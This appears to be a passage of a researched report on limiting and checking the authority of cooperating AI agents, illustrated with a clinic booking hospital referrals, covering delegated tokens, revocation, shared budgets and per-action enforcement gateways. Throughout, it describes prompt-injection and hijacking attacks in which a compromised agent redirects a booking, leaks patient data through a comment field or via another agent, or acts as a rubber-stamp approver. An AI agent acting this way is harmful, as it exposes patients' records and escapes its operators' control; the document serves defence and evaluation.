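The clinic's table of limits has no effect until it reaches the services that the agents call. The records database receives only a request and a credential, so the limits have to be in the credential or in a record it points to. Enforcing the limits is harder when agents pass work to one another, because the service then has to establish who is acting, for whom, and how much of the original authority is left.

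### Why the doctor's token should not travel

In the simplest design, the coordinating agent receives the doctor's own access token and copies it to the other three agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats this as common practice in agent frameworks. At the clinic, the copied token would let the messaging agent open every file the doctor can, although that agent needs only a phone number and the appointment details.

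Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash, because a thief can spend it as easily as the owner. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, says that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents carry them across many networks and tools. It adds that hiding who acted is especially serious for health information and payments.

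A shared token is also hard to withdraw from just one agent. If the booking agent misbehaves, the clinic can cancel the doctor's token, but that stops the other agents and locks out the doctor too.

### Building a credential for each hand-over

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker may control everything an agent's model writes. They ask for a system in which the agent still cannot exceed the authority it was explicitly given. Most of the components for such a system already exist.

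Each agent first needs its own identity. SPIFFE, an open specification for identifying running programs, gives every program a cryptographic identity document and replaces it automatically. The records agent can then prove its identity without holding anything that belongs to the doctor.

The next component is token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020. An agent sends the token it received to an authorisation server and gets back a new one for the next step. The new token includes the delegation chain, so the database can log that the records agent read the file on behalf of the doctor.

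The new token should also allow less than the old one. Token exchange makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the clinic's authorisation server has to compare each request with the token being exchanged and refuse any request for broader access.

Binding prevents someone who steals a token, for example by copying it out of a log, from using it. The server ties the token to a cryptographic key that only the receiving agent holds, and the agent must prove that it has the key whenever it uses the token. Two IETF standards do this. Mutual TLS makes both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity, and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) has the agent send a signed proof with its request.

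Finally, the token should expire soon, after an hour for the records agent, and the clinic should be able to cancel it earlier. Cancelling a token must also cancel every token derived from it, so the server has to record which token came from which, and the cancellation has to reach every service that might accept one of them.

### A macaroon for the referral

In the design above, an agent has to contact the server for every hand-over. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a credential without contacting it. They rely on HMAC, a function that produces a short code from a secret key and a text. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key.

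Suppose the records database holds a secret *K* and issues a macaroon for one job. Each restriction is signed with the previous signature as the key:

| Who adds it | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Records database | Identifier: "job 58, patient 1042" | s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| Doctor's software | r₁: "only the records agent may present this" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) |
| Doctor's software | r₂: "read only" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) |
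| Coordinating agent | r₃: "cardiac history, medicines and allergies" | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, r₃) |
| Coordinating agent | r₄: "until 15:00" | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, r₄) |

The records agent receives the identifier, the four restrictions in plain text and only the last signature, s₄. It sends all of this to the database with its request. The database starts from *K*, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s₄. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies all four restrictions. It should refuse the request if it doesn't understand one of them.

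The records agent can add a restriction, such as r₅ = "medicines only", because it has s₄, the key for computing the next signature, s₅ = HMAC(s₄, r₅). It cannot remove "until 15:00", because the shorter macaroon would need the signature s₃, and nobody can recover s₃ from s₄. Changing 15:00 to 18:00 fails for the same reason. The agent can add "all sections of the file", but this would not widen its access, because the request must still satisfy r₃.

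This protects against the agents that receive a macaroon, but not against those that passed it on. The coordinating agent has seen s₂ and could keep it, then use it to produce a version without r₃ and r₄. The doctor's software therefore has to add any limit that should bind the coordinating agent, which is why r₁ comes so early. With r₁ in place, the coordinating agent can narrow the credential but not use it, which fits the clinic's rule that this agent reads no medical data.

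Macaroons have a drawback when used between organisations, because checking one requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can also create new ones. The hospital could not verify the clinic's macaroons without also being able to forge them.

Biscuit, a later token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The clinic signs the first block of the token with its private key, and this block includes a fresh public key. The holder gets the matching private key and uses it to sign a second block, which contains further restrictions and another fresh public key. The holder then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The next holder can add blocks but cannot remove any, and the hospital can check the whole chain using only the clinic's public key.

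Neither format helps choose the right restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a 2026 system that combines macaroons with a step that selects permissions according to the meaning of the task. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening those permissions, but an overly broad initial selection remains valid.

### How far a broker confines a compromised agent

Dantuluri and Sundi turn these ideas into eight requirements and rate nine existing standards and token formats against them. For each requirement, the table lists the standards and formats they judge able to meet it directly.

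| Requirement | Able to meet it directly |
|---|---|
| Every hand-over traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| A hand-over can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A credential works only for its intended holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OAuth 2.1, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard), token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP authorisation |
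| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation promptly reaches the enforcement points | None |
| A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain | None |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

They consider the last requirement the most important, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any decision left to it. They based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications and invite corrections. Some corrections are probably needed, because two tables in the paper are inconsistent about how well MCP handles key rotation, revocation and logging.

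Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used frameworks. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building multi-agent systems, met none of the requirements by default. MCP partly met some of them and provided short-lived tokens, but it had no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The evidence varies in strength because they ran LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorisation system, so the finding is mainly useful for showing developers what they have to add.

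Their own solution is a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that sits between the agents and their tools. It checks every call and, at each hand-over, issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent. They compared it with a system that passes one broad token around, using 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with the broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

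The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 is less informative than it looks because the environment was synthetic and 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks that the researchers delegated. A larger environment would have produced a larger ratio. The useful result is that a compromised agent's reach stays the same when the organisation adds more tools. The researchers also assumed that each sub-task received the right permissions, which Noyan's classifier often failed to achieve. Even with the right permissions, a hijacked agent can still misuse any permissions it was given.

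The result also depends on sound workload identity. In one test, the attacker could impersonate the victim agent, and the stolen token worked. Dantuluri and Sundi had stated this assumption in advance, but a clinic would have to ensure that it holds. They have not yet tried the broker inside the frameworks or with a live model, and they have not released its code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

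### Agents with different owners

The broker works because all the agents trust one issuer. The clinic and the hospital may have no issuer they both trust, and each will want to decide for itself who can contact its agents.

In 2025 South and colleagues proposed a framework for "authenticated delegation" that builds on OAuth. According to the summary in *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), users register their agents with a provider and issue delegation tokens to them. Users can describe permissions in ordinary language, and the system translates them into a structured form for review. Syros and colleagues note that the proposal had no implementation, so its overhead has not been measured.

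SAGA, their own design, has both. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a registry of users and agents. A person must register each agent, and gives it a contact policy that lists who may contact it and how often. The hospital could allow booking agents from the clinic to contact its scheduling agent and refuse everyone else. A contact then works like this:

1. The booking agent asks the Provider for access to the scheduling agent.
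2. The Provider checks the hospital's policy and returns the scheduling agent's address with a one-time key.
3. The booking agent contacts the scheduling agent directly, and the two use the one-time key to derive a shared secret.
4. The scheduling agent issues a token, encrypted with that secret, that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The booking agent attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, the agent has to go back to the Provider for another key.

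The policy also sets how many one-time keys each contact may use. If the hospital allows ten keys and ten requests per token, one booking agent can make at most 100 requests before the hospital has to renew the agent's allowance. With tokens that allow more requests, agents contact the Provider less often, but a compromised agent has more time to act.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on scheduling a meeting, filing an expense report and writing a blog post, with the two agents and the Provider on three continents. SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task, less than 0.6% of the total time. In conference slides, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that they formally verified the protocol's authentication and secrecy, and that seven groups of servers could support about 270 million agents.

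SAGA stopped seven of the eight attacks in its evaluation. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long it stayed connected. The slides exclude prompt injection from the system's goals. A SAGA token controls whether and how often one agent may contact another, but not what either agent asks for, so the scheduling agent could still reply that it needs the patient's full history.

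The Provider is also a weak point. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes it as a single logically centralised entity that keeps the registry and enforces the contact policies. SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. If it didn't, it could give keys to agents that the hospital had excluded. Even when it follows the protocol, it learns which clinic contacted which department, and when.

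*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Provider but lets users set more detailed budgets. A user can limit the number of sessions an agent joins, the messages it sends in each session and the time it stays active. MAGIQ also replaces SAGA's cryptography with methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Draft US guidance recommends deprecating today's vulnerable public-key methods by 2030 and retiring them by 2035.

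The message budget uses a hash chain, which relies on a one-way function *H* much as a macaroon relies on HMAC. In simplified form, an agent with a budget of three messages picks a random value s₀ and computes s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). The user's software signs s₃ and the chain's length. The agent reveals s₂ with its first message, and the receiver checks that H(s₂) = s₃. The agent reveals s₁ with the second message and s₀ with the third, which leaves no values for a fourth. The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender's count. The time budget is weaker because it depends on an honest agent and a trusted clock.

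Avizeh and colleagues measured both systems:

| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, on the user's machine | 15 ms | 36 s |
| Data exchanged to set up a session | 2.1 KB | 88.7 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Computation per message, for the agent that starts the session | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Time added to a two-agent task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

With three agents, MAGIQ added 0.336 seconds. These delays hardly matter next to the time the language models take. Registering an agent takes 36 seconds but happens only once, which is acceptable for an agent that runs for months, but NIST notes that short-lived agents are common. If the clinic created three new agents for every referral, registering them would take almost two minutes of computation each time.

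### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Revocation is simple when authority passes along a single chain, but agents often serve several others. Suppose an appointments agent and a billing agent have each authorised the clinic's messaging agent to text the same patient. If the billing agent withdraws its delegation, the messaging agent should still be able to text the patient about the appointment.

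Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, model this as a graph *G*, in which each arrow, or edge, is a delegation from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Write reach(*G*) for all the agents that have such a path. Withdrawing an edge *e* should then remove authority from exactly these agents:

T(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

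These are the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. The messaging agent isn't one of them, because it is still reachable through the appointments agent.

Two simpler methods get this wrong. One revokes the receiving agent and everything below it, which would cut off the messaging agent. The other revokes in the same way, but only within one organisation's own registry. If the booking agent had let the hospital's scheduling agent see the patient's available dates, and the scheduling agent had passed this permission to an imaging agent, both hospital agents could keep their access after the clinic revoked the booking agent.

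Liu and colleagues replayed withdrawals of authority on workflows they had run in LangGraph. In 320 cases, the receiving agent had another valid source of authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all of them, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation preserved it in none. In 880 cases, the loss of authority should have crossed an organisational boundary, and the method limited to one organisation missed agents that should have lost authority every time. The workflows were real programs, but Liu and colleagues designed them, so the results don't measure how often these situations arise in practice.

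When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system should remove all of them from the graph before computing which agents are still reachable. Suppose the appointments agent and the billing agent both withdraw their delegations to the messaging agent, which should then lose its authority. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, neither one disconnects the messaging agent, so nothing is revoked. In tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. This matters most in an emergency, when a clinic is likely to withdraw many delegations together.

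VERA also lets the hospital check a revocation without asking a central authority. The hospital receives a signed intact path for every agent that keeps its authority, and a signed list of accepted delegations for every agent that loses it. The lists prevent a dishonest sender from hiding a surviving delegation. For graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents, computing which agents lose authority took 0.17 to 2.15 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took 46 to 464 milliseconds. A service does this work when it receives a revocation, not at every call. The evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph, so it still reveals a good deal about which agents work together.

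The rule that any one path is enough doesn't suit every permission. If two doctors must both approve a release, losing either approval should end the permission, and VERA would need a different formula. VERA also doesn't specify how services learn of a revocation. Suppose services rely on a stored permission for up to five minutes and notice of the revocation takes another minute to arrive. An agent that makes ten requests a minute could then make up to 60 after its authority has ended. Liu and colleagues give this maximum as *v*(TTL + δ), where *v* is the rate of requests, TTL is how long a stored permission lasts and δ is the delay in notice.

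Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can block future reads but cannot recall information that a recipient already has. Cancelling an agent's credential also does not cancel a request that the agent has already submitted.

### When several agents share one limit

Narrowing guarantees that no single agent receives more authority than its giver had, but several agents together can still exceed that authority. Suppose the coordinating agent may arrange one appointment and, to save time, sends a booking agent to each of two hospitals. Each agent carries a valid token for one booking, and the patient ends up with two appointments. Wei and Xiong's two agents, each allowed one purchase, exceed their shared limit in the same way.

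One solution is to divide the limit in advance. MAGIQ does this with messages. A coordinating agent with a budget of 30 can give three sessions ten each, and the user's software signs one value that covers all three. But one session may run out while another has messages left, and this approach doesn't work for something that can't be divided, such as a single appointment.

The booking agents therefore need a shared record of what is left, like the ledger in AGAC. AGAC checks what is left and reserves part of it in a single step, called atomic reservation. If these were separate steps, both agents could read "one booking left" before either had updated the record, and both would go ahead. Bounded Agents, another 2026 design with shared budgets, similarly assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

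Shared limits make macaroons less appealing. An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting anyone, but the macaroon does not show whether another agent has already used the booking. That requires a shared record, which somebody has to run, and work stops if the record is unavailable.

Timeouts are the hardest case. When a booking agent sends a request and gets no answer, the patient may end up with two appointments if the clinic releases the reservation, or none if it holds the reservation indefinitely. Ordinary software handles this by giving every retry the same identifier, so the service can recognise a repeated request. Zhou and Zhang warn that this may fail with agents, because an agent that gets no answer might change its plan, for example by splitting the request or trying another tool, and the new request would not carry the old identifier.

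Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request, the grant behind it and the reserved amount until the service reports what happened. The clinic would therefore check with the first hospital whether the booking went through before trying another. Some services cannot confirm this or cancel a pending request, so the clinic should find out which ones can before letting an agent book with them.

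### Which parts are standards

A clinic that wanted to build all this in late 2026 would find specifications at very different stages:

| Status | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Published IETF standards | Token exchange (RFC 8693), mutual TLS for OAuth (RFC 8705), resource indicators (RFC 8707), DPoP (RFC 9449) |
| Published by their own projects | SPIFFE, Biscuit, MCP authorisation, A2A |
| Drafts or emerging work | OAuth 2.1, OAuth with HTTP Message Signatures, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, Transaction Tokens |
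| Research designs | SAGA, MAGIQ, VERA |

MCP's current authorisation rules, dated July 28, 2026, treat each MCP server as a protected service under OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. A client must name the server it wants a token for, so a token for the clinic's calendar does not work at its records database. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the rules still provide no way to narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent, and no record that traces a chain of agents back to a person.

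A2A's signed agent cards identify the hospital's agent but do not limit what it may do. In 2025, Syros and colleagues found that A2A had no mechanism for specifying or enforcing which agents may contact which. The clinic would have to set such limits itself, for example with SAGA, which can carry A2A messages inside its own protected connections.

The IETF's OAuth working group met several times in September 2026 and scheduled more meetings for October. One proposal would bind tokens to keys through HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests, as an alternative to DPoP. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard. Two other drafts address gaps in agent systems more directly. WIMSE extends existing protocols for identifying programs, and Transaction Tokens would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents,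 to help ensure that the authorisation narrows along the way.

NIST has so far published questions and advice on agent identity. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked which standards exist or are emerging and how they might need to change for agents. The August post draws on the replies and argues that organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work only at a named service, and should not wait for new protocols to do so. A follow-up post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

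The clinic can follow the August advice for its own agents now. Its connection to the hospital needs more work, because Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile that makes every hand-over narrow, bound to its holder, short-lived and subject to checks outside the model. Until one exists, the clinic and the hospital would have to agree on a token format, whose keys to trust and how quickly each must act on the other's revocations.

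## Checking each action before it takes effect

A narrow, short-lived token doesn't restrain an agent unless an enforcement point checks each request against it. How much that check can prevent depends on where the enforcement point is placed and what information it uses.

### Where the enforcement point can sit

Suppose the booking agent calls a tool to reserve a slot at the hospital. The call starts in the agent's framework, passes through a gateway to an MCP server, and leaves as a network request to the hospital's booking service. The clinic or the hospital could check the call at any of these points, and would see different information at each.

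| Position | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The call, its arguments and the conversation that led to it | What the tool does internally; calls made with a stolen credential |
| Tool gateway | Calls from every agent that uses it, so it can keep a shared history | Tools built into an agent that bypass the gateway |
| Service | Every request that reaches it, including a thief's, and the actual record or account | The agent's task and what the agent has read |
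| Browser | The web requests behind each click | Anything outside the browser |
| Operating system | The files, processes and network connections that a tool uses | Which patient or purpose a connection serves |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a choice between the first two positions. A developer can add the software to the agent with a few lines of code, which covers the agent's built-in tools. A user who cannot change the code can route the agent's connections through a proxy, but this does not cover built-in tools. In a multi-agent system, one set of rules can apply to all the agents, or each agent can have its own. The clinic needs separate rules because its agents have different permissions.

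OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment service, for example, should itself enforce the payment threshold, which also stops a thief who calls the service directly. But the hospital's booking service has no record of which dates suit the patient or which text the doctor approved, so the clinic also needs its own gateway.

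### One booking call, argument by argument

Progent checks each tool call separately against a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions, such as "the department is cardiology and the deposit is at most €30". The software applies the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule, without using a language model to decide.

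When nobody knows the right value for an argument in advance, the rule has to cover where the value came from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes "within-tool hijacking", in which an attacker changes one argument, such as the recipient of a payment, without changing which tool the agent chooses. Its system classifies every argument as fixed, derived or free. A fixed argument must equal a value in the user's request or a trusted record. A derived argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session. The agent may choose the value of a free argument. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) similarly gives each argument a role, a minimum level of trust and a list of forbidden origins.

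The clinic could check its booking call like this:

| Argument | Value | Required source | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The hospital's cardiology scheduling agent | The clinic's directory | Exact match |
| Patient | 1042 | The doctor's request | Exact match |
| Referral | Version 3 | The doctor's approval | Same version |
| Slot | 14 December, 09:20 | The hospital's list of free slots, received in this session | On that list and among the patient's dates |
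| Deposit | €30 | The hospital's price | At most €30 |
| Comment | "Patient prefers mornings" | The booking agent | None |

Before running these tests, the gateway should freeze the call so that nothing can change between the check and the action. *PACE* (2026) does this by storing each argument as a value or as a reference to one version of a resource, and rejects the call if neither is possible. The gateway then confirms that the grant includes this tool, that the job has reached the right stage (the doctor has approved the referral), and that the one booking the grant allows has not been used. It reserves the booking in the same step as this check, then sends the call.

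Suppose the hospital's reply contains an injected instruction to use a new intake address. The tool, patient, slot and deposit stay the same, so the action would pass a check on the tool's name. It fails the destination check because the address came from a message and not from the directory.

The comment row is the weak one because ToolFence doesn't restrict free arguments. That is reasonable for something like a display colour, but this comment goes to another organisation, and an injected agent could paste the patient's medicines into it. The clinic should remove the field or replace it with a short list of fixed options.

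When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's checks on where arguments came from, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. They also collected 285 unauthorised calls and added ToolFence's checks one at a time. Checking only the tool stopped 31 calls, checking sources stopped 23 more, and checking the stage and the budget stopped 113 each. The last two figures are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because the researchers added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the set themselves.

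The five calls that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". A check on sources cannot catch this because the account came from the user, which is a legitimate source. Depending on the model, ToolFence also let through 20% to 38% of the attacks in a benchmark that spreads each attack over many steps, using several planted records that together make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job.

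Both systems did better on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an assistant reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and ToolFence reduced it from 21.2% to 0% with one model. The tests used different models, so they don't show which system is better.

An agent sometimes needs another permission partway through a job. In Progent, a language model proposes a new policy, and a solver (a program that decides logical questions exactly) compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. Instructions injected through an email may cause the model to propose a wider policy, but the solver will still classify it as wider, so it will need approval.

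### Rules on the history of calls

To catch permitted calls that add up to a leak, the enforcement point has to remember what happened earlier, including what other agents did.

SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), records this history as a graph. It starts with security attributes assigned to every agent, tool and database. As the agents work, it adds their calls and messages to the graph and looks for paths that match a policy. The matching policy determines whether SEAgent blocks the action, asks the user or allows it.

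The clinic's messaging agent may not open patient files, but it could ask the records agent to read one out "for the text message". Neither agent would break its own rules, since the messaging agent may send messages and the records agent may read files. This is another confused deputy, with the records agent in the compiler's role. The graph shows a path from the database through the records agent to the messaging agent, which a policy can forbid. SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, including this kind. Its protection depends on trustworthy tools and correct attributes.

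Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that originated in database research. Their monitor records each message, call and result as an event, and notes which earlier events may have influenced it. Three rules then prevent a common leak:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
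- An event has a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that has a secret.
- Deny an action if it sends data outside, is tainted and has a secret.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so they follow influence through any number of steps and agents.

These rules would also block the clinic's legitimate referral, because the booking agent has read untrusted messages from the hospital and the referral contains medical data. The clinic has to add an exception to the third rule, such as "unless the doctor approved this version for this recipient". Datalog can express this with "not".

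Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the clinic writes the rule. If nobody marked the patient's file as sensitive, the third rule doesn't apply and the file can leave, but if the approval is missing from the records, a rule that requires approval blocks the referral. The clinic should therefore deny disclosures by default and allow one only when recorded facts show that the rules permit it. Palumbo and colleagues report that their system was about as secure on AgentDojo as one that tracks labels on data, and completed substantially more tasks.

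### Confining processes and web requests

Checks on tool calls rely on the tool's behavior matching its description. But an MCP server is a program, so it could also read other files or contact other machines. *AgentBound* (2025) requires each server to have a manifest listing the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. A sandbox then blocks everything else, regardless of what the agent's prompt contains.

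Confinement is a coarse control. The clinic's booking tool needs the network, and a sandbox that lets it send a referral also lets it send a complete patient file. Confinement works best for tools that need very little access, such as a calendar tool that runs on the clinic's own machine and could do without the network.

Some hospitals may take bookings only through a web page, where the agent clicks buttons and there are no tool arguments to check. ceLLMate, which Zhou and Zhang describe, intercepts the browser's web requests instead. It links actions that people understand, such as making a purchase, to the requests that carry them out. The policy depends on these links being accurate, so a redesigned page could require new ones.

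### Six checks against the whole session

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines checks on single actions with a history that all the agents in a job share. At the start of a session, the system signs a record of the permitted actions, the budgets and the declared task. A gateway narrows this record at each hand-over and tests every action against it. An action has to pass all six checks:

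| Check | The gateway refuses an action if |
|---|---|
| Identity | It cannot verify the agent's place in the chain of delegation |
| Scope | The action is outside the narrowed grant, exceeds a budget or completes a forbidden combination |
| Context | The request belongs to another task or policy version |
| Approval | The action has a high impact score and no valid approval |
| Evidence | The log is unavailable |
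| Intent | The action doesn't fit the declared task |

The impact score is a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data are.

The most distinctive check is for forbidden combinations of actions. Each tool belongs to an action type, such as "read confidential data" or "send outside", and some pairs of types are forbidden. The gateway refuses an action if the action's type forms a forbidden pair with any type already used in the session. Agents can take either action in a pair, but the gateway then blocks the other, even if a different agent attempts it. Longer forbidden sequences cover indirect routes, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy to a colleague.

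Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under these assumptions:

- Every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair in X.
- The gateway decides on actions one at a time.
- X does not change during the session.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the guarantee is about as reliable as the list of pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. The guarantee also depends on assigning each action the right type. In another benchmark, two data-export tools passed the check because the software had classed them as "write" instead of "send outside".

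The clinic's job needs a forbidden pair, since one agent reads confidential data and another sends a referral outside. The design lets the task declared at the start exempt such a pair. But the exemption lasts for the whole session, during which the pair rule doesn't stop the booking agent from sending something else. The clinic would need argument checks to prevent that, and Muruaga leaves those to other systems.

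The evaluation has 3,154 test instances:

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 steps | 99 | Every decision was as expected |
| InjecAgent, prewritten attacks | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, other direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, prewritten attacks | 400 | Disruptive attacks fell from 100% to 0%, stealthy ones from 100% to 30% |
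| AgentDojo, completion of users' tasks | 949 | 13.9 or 8.6 percentage points lower |
| AgentDojo, compromised model | 609 | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| Attacks designed by Muruaga | 43 | Blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a prohibited outcome |

The two AgentDojo sets overlap, so there are fewer than 3,154 distinct cases. In the compromised-model test, the software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so a model's own resistance to manipulation could not improve the result. The design protects well against theft, which usually takes two steps, but is weak against harm that takes only one permitted action. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in this test, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

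The checks add little delay. On an idle laptop, all six took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of decisions, excluding network delays and writing to the log. In two runs on a busy machine, the equivalent figures were 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds.

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In the strict setting, where the gateway refused every action that needed approval, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks than without the system. In the interactive setting, where a simulated person gave the approvals, the drop was 8.6 points, ranging from 13.0 points for team messaging to zero for travel. A clinic would therefore need staff to finish some bookings by hand even if someone were always available to approve requests.

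The attack that got through in the last row of the table did its reading in one session and its sending in another. This worked because the history restarts with each session. The clinic should therefore run each referral as a single session instead of opening a new one for each sub-task.

### When the approving agent is compromised

Some systems have one agent review another's proposal and sign an approval. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the reviewer is compromised. Their pipeline has a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves actions, and an executor that carries them out on a database of emails. They ran each of 60 tasks three times, and 24 of the tasks were unsafe.

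The executor checks for a signed token that is valid for one task and one use, and separately checks whether the policy permits the action. In the main attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approves everything and holds the signing key. All the unsafe actions went ahead without the checks and none did with both, although the validator was compromised every time.

The researchers then tried each check alone. The token was no better than no defence, while the policy lookup stopped every unsafe action. The token's signature proves only that someone with the key issued the approval, and the attacker had the key. Neither a more advanced signature nor single-use tokens would help, because a compromised approver can sign with any key it holds and can sign a new token each time. Tokens still protect against attackers who lack the key, but this experiment didn't test that.

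The researchers compared the two checks in a single run of the 60 tasks. In the main test, they derived the policy from the same labels they used for scoring, so it could hardly fail. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe actions, but the same team wrote the list and the tasks. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of why the signature fails, since it gives little idea of how often a real policy would be right.

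A second attack planted a fake approval in a document. It never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, but it caused the validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed claims of approval before the review reduced that share to 7.4%. The validator then wrongly approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor stopped all of them.

If the clinic let an agent approve referrals in place of the doctor, its gateway should likewise check each referral against the clinic's own limits, even if the signature is valid.

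### Checks and approvals that go wrong

A check can approve an action on a named object before establishing which object the name refers to. Suppose the doctor approves a file called "referral-1042", and the records agent then saves a longer version under the same name. The name still matches, so the hospital receives text that nobody approved. Comparing the version in the approval record with the version sent would reveal the change. ZTAC, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, identifies the object before deciding and confirms at the time of use that the action reaches the same object.

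Retrying an action after a timeout can repeat its effect, so ToolFence holds the reservation until it has a receipt or proof that the action did not take effect. A reservation without a receipt is an early warning, and two hospital bookings under one grant mean the control has failed.

An approval can also remain valid after the conditions that justified it have changed. Muruaga ties each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact action, target and arguments, and makes it expire after a set time or one use. In tests, the gateway refused expired approvals, reused approvals and approvals that came with changed arguments. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the reasons for the approval. If the patient withdraws consent while the referral waits in a queue, the call still matches the one the doctor approved, so the gateway has to check the current grant again just before sending. This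 check matters most where the log shows long gaps between approval and action.

Finally, people approve by habit, as the vendor's figure of 93% suggests. One remedy is to ask less often. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions and so needed a decision. Another is to limit what a careless approval can do. Progent's attack rate on AgentDojo was 1.0% even when every widening was accepted automatically, and careful human review reduced it to 0%. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which alone reduced the attack rate to 2.5%, so the system did not depend much on an attentive user.

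OpenAI recommends that approval requests show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. If the request reads "Send referral version 3 to the hospital's cardiology department", the doctor can check the document and the recipient, which "Allow the mail tool?" leaves out. If the doctor approves every request within a second or two, the clinic could occasionally insert one that should be refused, to test whether the doctor is reading them.

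### How OpenAI's guidance compares

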